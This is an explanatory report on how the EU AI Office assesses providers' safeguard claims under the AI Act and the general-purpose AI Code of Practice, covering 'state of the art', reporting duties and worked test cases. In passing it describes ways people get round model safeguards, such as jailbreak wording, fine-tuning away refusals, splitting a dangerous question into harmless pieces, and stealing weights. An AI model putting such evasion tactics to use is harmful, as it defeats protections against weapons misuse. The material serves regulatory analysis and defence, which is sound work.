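# How the EU AI Office checks safeguard claims under the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

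## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the AI Office

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models in the EU. It works under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act gives the supervisory powers to the Commission, which uses them through the AI Office.

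Companies with the most advanced models must control the risk of large-scale harm from those models. Many have committed to do so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in particular its Safety and Security chapter. A company that signs the chapter must tell the AI Office what protections it has put in place for a model and why they are good enough. A safeguard claim is a statement that a protection works well enough or reflects the state of the art (roughly, the forefront of research and practice). The company nearly always knows far more about the model than the officials reading the claim.

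### Which models carry the extra duties

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

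The AI Act singles out a much smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a failure or misuse could do damage across the EU, for instance to public health or security. Because capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities at this level if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. In July 2025 the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this group.

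A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the label in that notification by arguing that the model lacks such capabilities. The duties apply from the time the model reaches the threshold, even if the provider contests the label. If the argument succeeds, the duties end only when the Commission informs the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

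Where a company has its headquarters makes no difference, provided that it makes the model available in the EU. Nor does open-source release exempt a model with systemic risk. Companies that modify someone else's model are in a different position, because in the Commission's reading they become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Whoever does it will normally stay outside these duties, and the original provider presumably has to reckon with the possibility when it judges its own safeguards. (The Commission's guidelines do not bind anyone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.)

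### Four duties and four risks

Article 55(1) of the AI Act places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

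Safeguard claims arise mostly under the duties to mitigate risk and to protect the model. Evaluations supply much of the evidence for these claims, and an incident report can later show that a claim was wrong. CSET complained that it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice, and the Code is supposed to fill that gap.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give signatories two routes to the risks they must examine. On one, the signatory works through a structured process to find the systemic risks that its particular model might pose. The other is a fixed list of four specified systemic risks, which every signatory has to examine whatever its own process turns up:

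- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: for example, a model walks a novice through the production of a pathogen.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model makes serious attacks on computer systems easier, say on a power grid or a hospital network.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses a model to distort what large numbers of people believe or do, or to steer a few people who make weighty decisions.

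When enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside these four, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Code, signatories identify such threats through their own process.

### Kinds of safeguard

The Code has two kinds of safeguard. Safety mitigations change how a model behaves or what people can do with it, and security mitigations stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it.

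Data filtering is the earliest safety mitigation in a model's life. A developer might, for example, remove laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses from the training text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Input and output filters are programs separate from the model that check each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. A company can also restrict access, for instance by offering a model's strongest hacking abilities only to security firms it has vetted. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as one account rephrasing the same blocked question two hundred times.

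The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments to the AI Act usually called the AI Omnibus, names several of the same techniques in connection with a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

Security mitigations mainly protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model. For example, a company may let only a handful of employees copy the weights, and only when a second person approves. Such rules matter because filters, access restrictions and abuse monitoring generally run on the company's own servers, so anyone who steals the weights, or downloads a model released openly, gets the model without them. Only the protection inside the model remains, and further training can remove refusals.

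Whether a safeguard works therefore depends on where it is used. Samwald and colleagues limit their chapter to models rather than the products built on them, but they still expect signatories to consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when people use the model, because both can affect whether a mitigation works.

### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have since confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that provide models with systemic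 risk.

Article 55(2) of the Act allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties, but following a code does not create a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume the provider complies with the Act. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offered this presumption, but the Act attaches it to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, according to the legal text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The European Union later stated in a recital to the Omnibus that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Samwald and colleagues had already written into the Code's first objective that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that carries out every measure therefore has a good argument that it meets Article 55, but the Commission can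 still reject that argument.

Signing the Code makes supervision more predictable. The European Commission has said that, for companies that adhere to the Code, it will focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence, and that being open about their measures earns these companies more trust. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the Code, they decide whether to sign the new version. The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company remains a signatory.

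A provider that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark for non-signatories too. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to test their models, since the AI Office will know less about what they do.

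One benefit of signing the Code is that the AI Office asks signatories fewer questions, on the theory that they have already told it what it needs to know. This is reasonable if the documents they submit are informative. The AI Office has to be able to notice when a signatory's documents contain too little information, because lighter supervision is then inappropriate.

### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo.

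Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, bringing that chapter's total to 22 signatories. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". The total is a poor measure of how many companies the chapter affects, because a provider with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, may still sign the chapter and name the models to which it will apply the measures. Several of the smaller signatories are probably in that position.

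Meta is the most prominent American company that has not signed the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. No Chinese developer has signed either, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. If these companies place models with systemic risk on the EU market, they have the same four duties as OpenAI or Google, but the AI Office has to judge their safeguards without the reports it would have received under the Code.

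### The dates, and what the AI Omnibus changed

Three dates matter for providers of these models.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to models newly placed on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

In the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone under these rules, and the European Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. This leniency has now ended. The 2027 deadline covers only models released before August 2025, which are now much less capable than the newest leading models.

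The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their Article 55 duties.

The AI Omnibus became law in July 2026, days before the enforcement date. For providers of models with systemic risk, it did not change the Article 55 duties, the three dates above, or the Commission's powers to investigate and fine. The delays that news coverage focused on affect other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product.

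Three of its changes affect these providers indirectly. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act, a binding legal measure, to give a code of practice general validity. It now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result. CSET had expected an implementing act for the Code in 2025.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. OpenAI therefore has one supervisor for both its models and ChatGPT, the product built on them. The AI Office received new powers for this task, including the power to inspect business premises in the EU, but these apply to its supervision of AI systems. Its powers over the models come from separate articles, which the Omnibus did not amend.

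Supervising more systems takes more work, so the lawmakers added a sentence to Article 64 of the Act providing that the AI Office is to receive adequate resources for enforcement. A related recital calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. Neither provision sets an amount, and both leave that to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

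## What "state of the art" means for a safeguard

Even an expert official needs a standard for judging a safeguard. The Code has three terms that might provide one, "best practice", "state of the art" and "appropriate", and Samwald and colleagues define all of them in its glossary. The terms have different meanings in the Code, although they are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. For most of its safeguards, a company must show that they are "appropriate".

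### The three definitions

A method is best practice if providers of models with systemic risk accept it as one of those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". The test is therefore the opinion of a small industry. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The glossary has no rule for how many providers must agree or how to determine whether they do.

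Companies' publications offer some evidence of which methods they consider state of the art. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with the commitments and practices that leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. Such commitments are only a rough guide, because a company may think a method is the best available and still not promise to pay for it.

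The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This definition isn't limited to providers' own work, so the forefront may lie in a university laboratory. It also covers governance, so the forefront may be a better way of making decisions rather than better software.

A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either. Best practice and state of the art describe how a method compares with others, while appropriateness depends on whether the method works against a particular risk.

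"State of the art" is most sensibly read to include the most advanced method known, even when every provider uses it. Read literally, the words "goes beyond" would exclude that method once every provider had adopted it and accepted it as the best, because it would then be best practice. A duty to use the state of the art would therefore require something nobody has, which is unlikely to be what the drafters meant. Recital (i) supports the broader reading because it requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

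### Where the Code requires the state of the art

Some of the Code's measures require the state of the art, and others require only what is appropriate or adequate. The Framework in the first row is a signatory's company-wide document describing how it assesses risks, decides which are acceptable and chooses safeguards.

| Task | Standard | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | State of the art | Commitment 1, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 |
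| Model evaluations | At least state of the art | Measure 3.2 |
| Risk modelling (how a model could lead to harm) | At least state of the art | Measure 3.3 |
| Risk estimation (how likely and how severe the harm is) | At least state of the art | Measure 3.4 |
| Elicitation (bringing out everything a model can do) | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.2 |
| Tests of whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.3 |
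| Benchmarks showing that a model is no riskier than an earlier one | At least state of the art | Appendix 2.2 |
| Risk scenarios | Appropriate | Measure 2.2 |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate | Measure 3.5 |
| Risk tiers and safety margins | Appropriate | Measure 4.1 |
| Safety mitigations | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust | Measure 5.1 |
| Security mitigations | Adequate protection, appropriate mitigations | Commitment 6, Measure 6.2 |

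Broadly, signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to find out how dangerous a model is, and appropriate methods to make it less dangerous. The state-of-the-art requirement covers the testing of a safeguard but not the safeguard itself. A company could in principle protect its model with a simple keyword filter, which programmers have used for decades, but it would have to test that filter by attacking it with the best known techniques.

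The AI Act has a similar division. Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced by Eduverse, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Point (b), which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, does not use the phrase, and point (d) requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. So neither the Act nor the Code expressly requires state-of-the-art safeguards. Samwald and colleagues, however, extended the phrase to risk modelling and risk estimation, where the Act does not use it.

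There is a good reason to treat safeguards differently from evaluation methods, whether or not the drafters had it in mind. Researchers can compare two evaluation methods by running both on the same model and seeing which finds more, but a safeguard's value depends much more on its surroundings. For example, even the most advanced input filter doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

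The phrase "state of the art" might still apply to safeguards indirectly, through the Framework. The Framework must be state of the art and must outline the safeguards the company would need at each level of risk, so a Framework full of outdated safeguards arguably falls short. However, once the model is on the market, a signatory must review its Framework at least every 12 months, and Measure 1.3 requires that review to assess whether the Framework's measures are appropriate for the risks. That suggests a Framework can be state of the art as a system for managing risk even if some of its safeguards are not.

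### What an appropriate safeguard has to do

Measure 5.1 covers most claims about safety mitigations. Mitigations must be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and signatories must take into account how they release and distribute the model. Adversarial pressure comes from people trying to defeat the safeguard. They may jailbreak the model, wording a request so that the model answers a question it would normally refuse, or fine-tune it, training it a little further until the refusals disappear.

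The Code also defines "including", which introduces the minimum that a requirement contains, so robustness is compulsory. The techniques listed in Measure 5.1, from data filtering to staged access, are examples, and a signatory may choose others.

Under Commitment 5, safety mitigations must be robust enough to keep systemic risks acceptable, and each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. A signatory that tolerates more risk can therefore use weaker safeguards. The Code limits this freedom but still leaves signatories considerable discretion. For each of the four specified risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, justify how they use those tiers, and add a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards.

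The security side is more concrete. A signatory has to specify which attackers it wants to keep out, and the glossary describes one type in detail: roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. The Code also lists particular measures, such as encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security, and a signatory that departs from any of them must achieve the same objective in another way. For jailbreaks, there is no comparable attacker with a budget and a number of months. Two companies could both report that their filters are sufficiently robust, one having in mind a bored teenager and the other a well-funded laboratory. (When they test their models, they must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse them in the scenarios they have identified.)

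Recital (a) is one of two recitals that affect how strict "appropriate" is. In it, signatories accept that a measure will often have to be "at least the state of the art" to count as appropriate, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A strict reader would conclude that safeguards must normally be state of the art, with that single narrow exception. A lenient reader would stress the word "often" and add that the glossary lists best practice as a way of being appropriate, with no such condition.

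The recital does not turn Measure 5.1 into a duty to use the state of the art, as the lenient reader says. Samwald and colleagues wrote that duty explicitly in half a dozen other places and left it out here. But the recital has to mean something, and the most natural meaning is that a company using a less advanced safeguard has to explain why. It would be a weak explanation that competitors use the same safeguard, because that shows at most that the safeguard is best practice.

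Under Recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient alternative means, the innovation should also count as advancing the state of the art and merits consideration for wider adoption. Progress can also mean making a safeguard more precise. Samwald and colleagues give the example of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in biomedicine, which is harder than making it refuse every question about viruses.

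### What a company claims when it uses the label

A signatory does not have to call a safeguard state of the art, but it may want to, for its reputation or to support the argument that the safeguard is appropriate. If it relies on the label to show that it follows the Code, Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a justification for the AI Office.

A company that calls its safeguard state of the art is claiming that the safeguard is at the forefront, so it has to compare it with the alternatives, including work by academics and competitors. Saying "We use advanced classifiers" is not enough, because it doesn't compare the safeguard with anything. The company could instead say "Our filter blocked more attacks than the three strongest published methods when an outside team tested all four on this model", which someone could check.

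The comparison also needs a date, because a filter that led the field in March may be ordinary by October. The Code accounts for such changes better for evaluations than for safeguards. Samwald and colleagues list a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods among the grounds for updating a Model Report, the document about a particular model that goes to the AI Office. They give no similar example for when a better safeguard appears.

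A safeguard can be state of the art and still not be good enough. If the best known defence against jailbreaks fails one time in twenty, and a single successful jailbreak could help someone make a pathogen, the risk may be unacceptable. In that case, Measure 4.2 forbids the signatory to proceed until the risk is acceptable, and if necessary the signatory must restrict the model or keep it off the market.

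The European Commission uses the phrase more loosely when it describes the whole chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risks. Carrying out every measure in the chapter shows that a company has followed good procedures, but not that any particular filter is at the forefront.

### Who decides where the forefront is

The definitions do not identify a single method as state of the art. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art in risk modelling is, even though the Code makes it compulsory.

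Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have broken possible reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the results. This works because they can list most of the relevant failures in advance. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for AI, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that sets risk thresholds with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network links probabilities so that, for instance, the chance of a cyberattack reaching its final stage depends on whether the earlier stages succeed. A workshop with 22 experts and the analysis that followed it produced a research agenda but did not settle which proposal is better.

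Measure 3.4 allows a signatory to express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" or as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. An official who receives one estimate in each form will struggle to tell which company used the better method.

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for settling such questions. It is an April 2026 memo by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, and The Future Society, a think tank. It starts from the same gap, which is that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. Three of the memo's seventeen authors also worked on Jackson and colleagues' paper, so the agreement between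 the two works counts for less than if they were independent. Another of the memo's authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the chapter. The memo does not bind the AI Office.

In the glossary, best practice rests on what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice. The memo therefore argues that provider acceptance cannot be what makes a measure state of the art, and that a wider community of scholars, civil society and independent experts must make that judgement.

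The conclusion doesn't quite follow from this argument. A method can go beyond best practice by working better, whoever judges it, and a provider might show that with its own tests. A stronger reason for the conclusion is that a provider has an interest in how its own safeguard is judged, and so do its competitors, who would have to match any safeguard they recognised as superior. The definition also begins with research, much of which takes place outside these companies.

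The next premise is that anyone, including providers, can advance the state of the art if the evidence is robust. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), The Future Society's summary of the memo, lists peer review, independent reproduction and expert elicitation (the structured collection of expert judgements) as ways to validate a claim.

A candidate measure then has to meet three criteria:

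- Availability: providers can technically adopt the measure now. An idea that might work one day does not count. A provider need not publish everything about the method, and partial disclosure may be enough where full disclosure would create security problems or make the method less effective.
- Proportionality: the measure offers the best trade-off between effectiveness and burden. Where risks are high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures even at greater cost.
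- Verifiability: people other than the provider can scrutinise the claim. This requires clear documentation of the method and, where the claim rests on experiments, results that others can reproduce.

Eder and colleagues ground these criteria in EU legal precedent. EU law often refers to the state of the art without listing which techniques qualify. For example, Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures that take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, and the nature and scope of the data processing (Euro Security, *The GDPR in the AI era*). The law therefore does not require the same protection from a hospital as from a bakery, though both hold personal data.

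Unlike the GDPR, which treats the state of the art as one consideration alongside cost, the Code's measures on evaluation and risk modelling make it a minimum requirement, and the definition leaves out cost. Recital (c) contains a general principle of proportionality, which comes from Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, but it relates effort to the size of the risk and does not mention the company's budget. The memo makes burden part of the test for what counts as state of the art, which brings the Code closer to the GDPR.

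The proposal ends with a procedure in which someone monitors where existing measures fall short, for example because a new risk has appeared. Anyone, including researchers and companies, can then develop a remedy and send the evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office assesses whether the remedy meets the criteria, with help from the scientific panel if needed, and announces the result.

The Future Society recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to assess effectiveness, open secure channels for evidence, and regularly consult existing networks such as the national AI safety and security institutes. Under its proposal, the scientific panel would give opinions on disputed claims. The European Commission announced the panel's members a few weeks later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Future Society also proposes that the AI Office keep a register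 of measures that currently count as state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details. The Signatory Taskforce already offers a way to tell providers which measures count, but a register would also inform everyone else.

The AI Office could give such guidance some force without new legislation, because signatories recognise in recital (i) that the chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance". In their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter also recommended that the AI Office provide ongoing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

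### Objections to the memo's approach

Companies are likely to object to the cost. If any academic can advance the forefront, a provider might have to rebuild its protections whenever a promising paper appears. The proportionality criterion addresses much of this objection, because a method that costs ten times as much for a marginal gain would not qualify. Recital (f) also helps by treating a cheaper method with equal results as progress. However, the provider knows what a measure would cost and the AI Office mostly does not, so a provider that dislikes a measure still has an incentive to overstate its cost.

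Secrecy is a harder problem because a detailed description of how a filter recognises dangerous questions would help anyone trying to get past it, and companies also want to keep good methods from competitors. The memo proposes partial disclosure, secure submission and restricted access to the register, and Articles 55(3) and 78 of the Act already require the authorities to keep what they receive confidential. This protects the method while the AI Office reviews it. But verifiability requires independent scrutiny, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A workable compromise might be to let a few vetted testers attack the safeguard without seeing how it works. That would show how often it fails, but would not give other researchers what they need to build on it.

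Experts can also take a long time to agree. The Code normally requires an updated Model Report every six months for a company's most capable models, and peer review of a single paper can take longer than that. Eder and colleagues do not rely on peer review alone, since independent reproduction can be quicker and the scientific panel could give an opinion on a particular dispute. Even so, Jackson and colleagues' experience with risk modelling suggests that experts will not agree on some questions for years. A regulator can still reject methods that are clearly worse than the alternatives, which is easier than identifying the best one. The delay also matters less for safeguards, because under Measure 5.1 the AI Office can ask whether a safeguard withstands attack without first deciding whether it is state of the art.

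The objection from legal certainty is that a company should be able to know what the law requires before the Commission fines it. According to the think tank interface, the Act was deliberately worded broadly because specific rules become obsolete, but vague rules leave companies unsure what to do. The Code was meant to fill in the detail, but according to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it still gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, said that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

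A register would help with this, which is probably the best argument for having one, but it would also create two problems. Companies would need time to adopt a newly listed measure, so the AI Office would have to decide how long the old one remains acceptable. Companies might also treat the register as a checklist and stop looking for better safeguards. The AI Office could reduce that risk by stating that a listed safeguard still has to be robust enough for the model in question.

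### Four test cases

Suppose every provider relies on refusal training to stop its model from explaining how to make nerve agents, and testers regularly get the answer anyway. Refusal training is best practice if providers accept it as the best method available. It is state of the art only on a generous reading, in which the best known method counts even when everyone already uses it. Even if it meets both definitions, it is not appropriate as the only safeguard, because a safeguard that testers regularly defeat is not sufficiently robust. It might be appropriate as one of several layers, or in a model too weak at chemistry for its answers to matter. If no better method exists, a provider still cannot justify releasing the model by arguing that it did all that was technically possible, because Measure 4.2 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before release.

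Now suppose a university team publishes a filter that stops most of those attacks, and no company has deployed it. The filter can be state of the art, because the definition includes the forefront of research, but it cannot be best practice until providers accept it. Under the memo's criteria, much depends on whether other researchers have reproduced the result and whether the filter works on a large commercial model at a tolerable cost. A result from one small model would not be enough. Even if the filter meets the criteria, providers have no express duty to install it, but recital (a) makes it hard for them to keep a weaker safeguard without explaining why. The rule for evaluations is stricter. Measure 3.2 requires them to be at least state of the art, so if the team had instead published a better way of testing models, signatories would have to use it or something as good.

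A provider may rely on a secret method that only it has, because the definition of "appropriate" expressly allows methods more innovative than the state of the art. It must be able to show that the method works, however, and its own claim is poor evidence of that. Under the memo's approach, it could call the method state of the art only after disclosing enough for independent people to check the claim. Competitors cannot adopt a method they know nothing about, so it fails the availability criterion for them, and the AI Office could not reasonably hold its absence against them. This gives the provider a reason to keep the method secret, because once it shares the method, competitors may have to match it and the provider loses its lead. In recital (e), signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but the Code does not oblige them to share their safeguards.

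The last case is a simple, old method that removes the risk entirely. Suppose a company trains an experimental model with alarming abilities in biology, decides it doesn't need the model, and securely deletes every copy of the weights. Deletion is not at the forefront of research, but it is appropriate under recital (a), which allows a less advanced method when it conclusively rules out the risk. Ruling out the risk conclusively is difficult, because the company has to know that no employee kept a copy and that no thief took one earlier. Most simple methods are also less final than deletion. If a company says that its model is harmless because it removed all the dangerous biology from the training data, it has to test whether the model can infer the missing knowledge. Under the Code, that test must be at least state of the art, even though the safeguard need not be.

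## What signatories must record and report about safeguards

The AI Office learns about most safeguards from documents that the signatory writes itself. The Framework outlines which safeguards the signatory's models would need at each level of risk, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the signatory's final approval. The Model Report describes what the signatory did for a particular model. The signatory keeps some other records unless the AI Office asks for them.

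Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. To prevent this, the company filters the model's inputs and outputs. It claims that the filter is state of the art, that it withstands determined attempts to get around it, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Why the company accepts the remaining risk

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. For the biology filter, the company might argue that the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests and that abuse monitoring would catch most of the people who keep trying. It would also have to explain how much room for error it left in case attackers find a weakness its testers missed.

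The company must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, such as the publication of a jailbreak that reliably gets past the filter. This helps officials because a company that has already named that condition will find it awkward to argue later that the jailbreak changes nothing. But the conditions are only useful if they are specific. "A significant change in the threat environment" could mean almost anything, and Samwald and colleagues set no standard for how precise a condition has to be.

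Measure 7.2 also requires an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision.

### The description of each safeguard

Point 2 of Measure 7.3 is the main reporting requirement for safety mitigations. The company must describe all the safety mitigations it has implemented, how they fulfil Measure 5.1, and their limitations. Because Measure 5.1 requires sufficient robustness under attack, the company must explain how the biology filter works and why it holds up when people try to defeat it.

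Samwald and colleagues give one example of a limitation: training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour can make that behaviour harder to spot later. The biology filter might miss questions in languages with few speakers, or a dangerous question split across twenty innocent-looking ones. Companies have little incentive to describe such weaknesses at length, but they have some reason not to hide them. Their own test records may show what they knew, and the Commission can fine a provider for supplying misleading information.

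Most of the supporting evidence falls under point 1 of the same measure. The company must supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. The samples let an official see whether an attack on the filter was a serious attempt or a clumsy question that any filter would catch. Five samples are enough for that, but they will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts.

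Point 1 also requires the company to compare the risks with the safeguards in place to the risks when testers have brought out everything the model can do. An official can learn from this comparison how much the company thinks its safeguards achieve together, but not necessarily how much the filter contributes. If the model itself refuses most dangerous requests, a weak filter could look effective in the combined result.

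Under point 4, the company describes at a high level any new or materially updated safeguards it intends to implement for future versions and more advanced models. The AI Office would have reason to ask about a plan to replace the biology filter within six months, for example.

### Security mitigations

Under point 3 of Measure 7.3, the company must also describe its Security Goal (the attackers it wants to keep out), all the security mitigations it has implemented, and how they meet the goal. The description must include how closely the mitigations align with international standards or other guidance, such as the research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights. If the company has replaced a security mitigation listed in the Code, it must justify the substitute.

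Security claims are easier to check on paper because the Code lists particular security mitigations, so an official can go through them and see what is missing. The Code has no such list of compulsory safety mitigations, and a company that never considered a filter does not have to explain why it lacks one. The security entry is weaker in one respect, because point 3 does not expressly require the company to describe the limitations of its security mitigations, whereas point 2 does for safety mitigations.

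The security entry also matters for the biology filter, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without it.

### Reports from outsiders

Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from independent security reviewers and from the independent external evaluators who took part in the required model evaluations. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report does not mean that the company endorses it. The company must explain its choice of evaluator with reference to the evaluator's qualifications or, if no independent evaluator took part, explain why the Code allowed it to go without one.

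The duty applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and those obligations often come from contracts between the company and its evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the terms on which outsiders tested OpenAI's GPT-5. Evaluators who tested the released model independently could publish without the company's approval. Those who tested it before release worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval to publish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did publish its full report, but in other cases OpenAI wrote its own summary of the evaluator's main findings and let the evaluator check it for factual accuracy.

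A company's summary is better if the evaluator has checked it, but it can be accurate and still leave out the evaluator's doubts. If an outside team tested the biology filter for two weeks and thought the test needed two months, the AI Office would want to read that in the team's own words.

### Updates

A safeguard can weaken even if the model doesn't change, because attackers learn how to get around it. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Examples include serious incidents, near misses, material changes in the model's capabilities, and the occurrence of a condition that the company listed under Measure 7.2. A specific condition, such as "a reliable public jailbreak", provides a clear trigger for an update and leaves the company less room to argue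 that none is needed than a vaguer condition would.

If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the update before the changed version reaches the market. In other cases, it should finish within a reasonable time. The rule for deliberate changes refers to "a model", so it may not cover changes to a filter that runs separately.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change that reduced biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85% in the company's tests. A fallback occurs when the system responds to a biology question by switching to a less capable model. Anthropic made the change to stop the safeguards from triggering on harmless questions, such as those about laboratory results or symptoms. The 85% figure does not show whether the safeguards still trigger on dangerous questions. Under Measure 7.6, Anthropic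 would have to update its Model Report if the change materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. If the safeguards still caught the dangerous questions, Anthropic might not have to update the report.

Each company must also provide an update on its most capable models every six months. It can skip the update for a model if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what it has access to, such as tools) have not changed, or if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month. It can also skip the update if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every identified risk.

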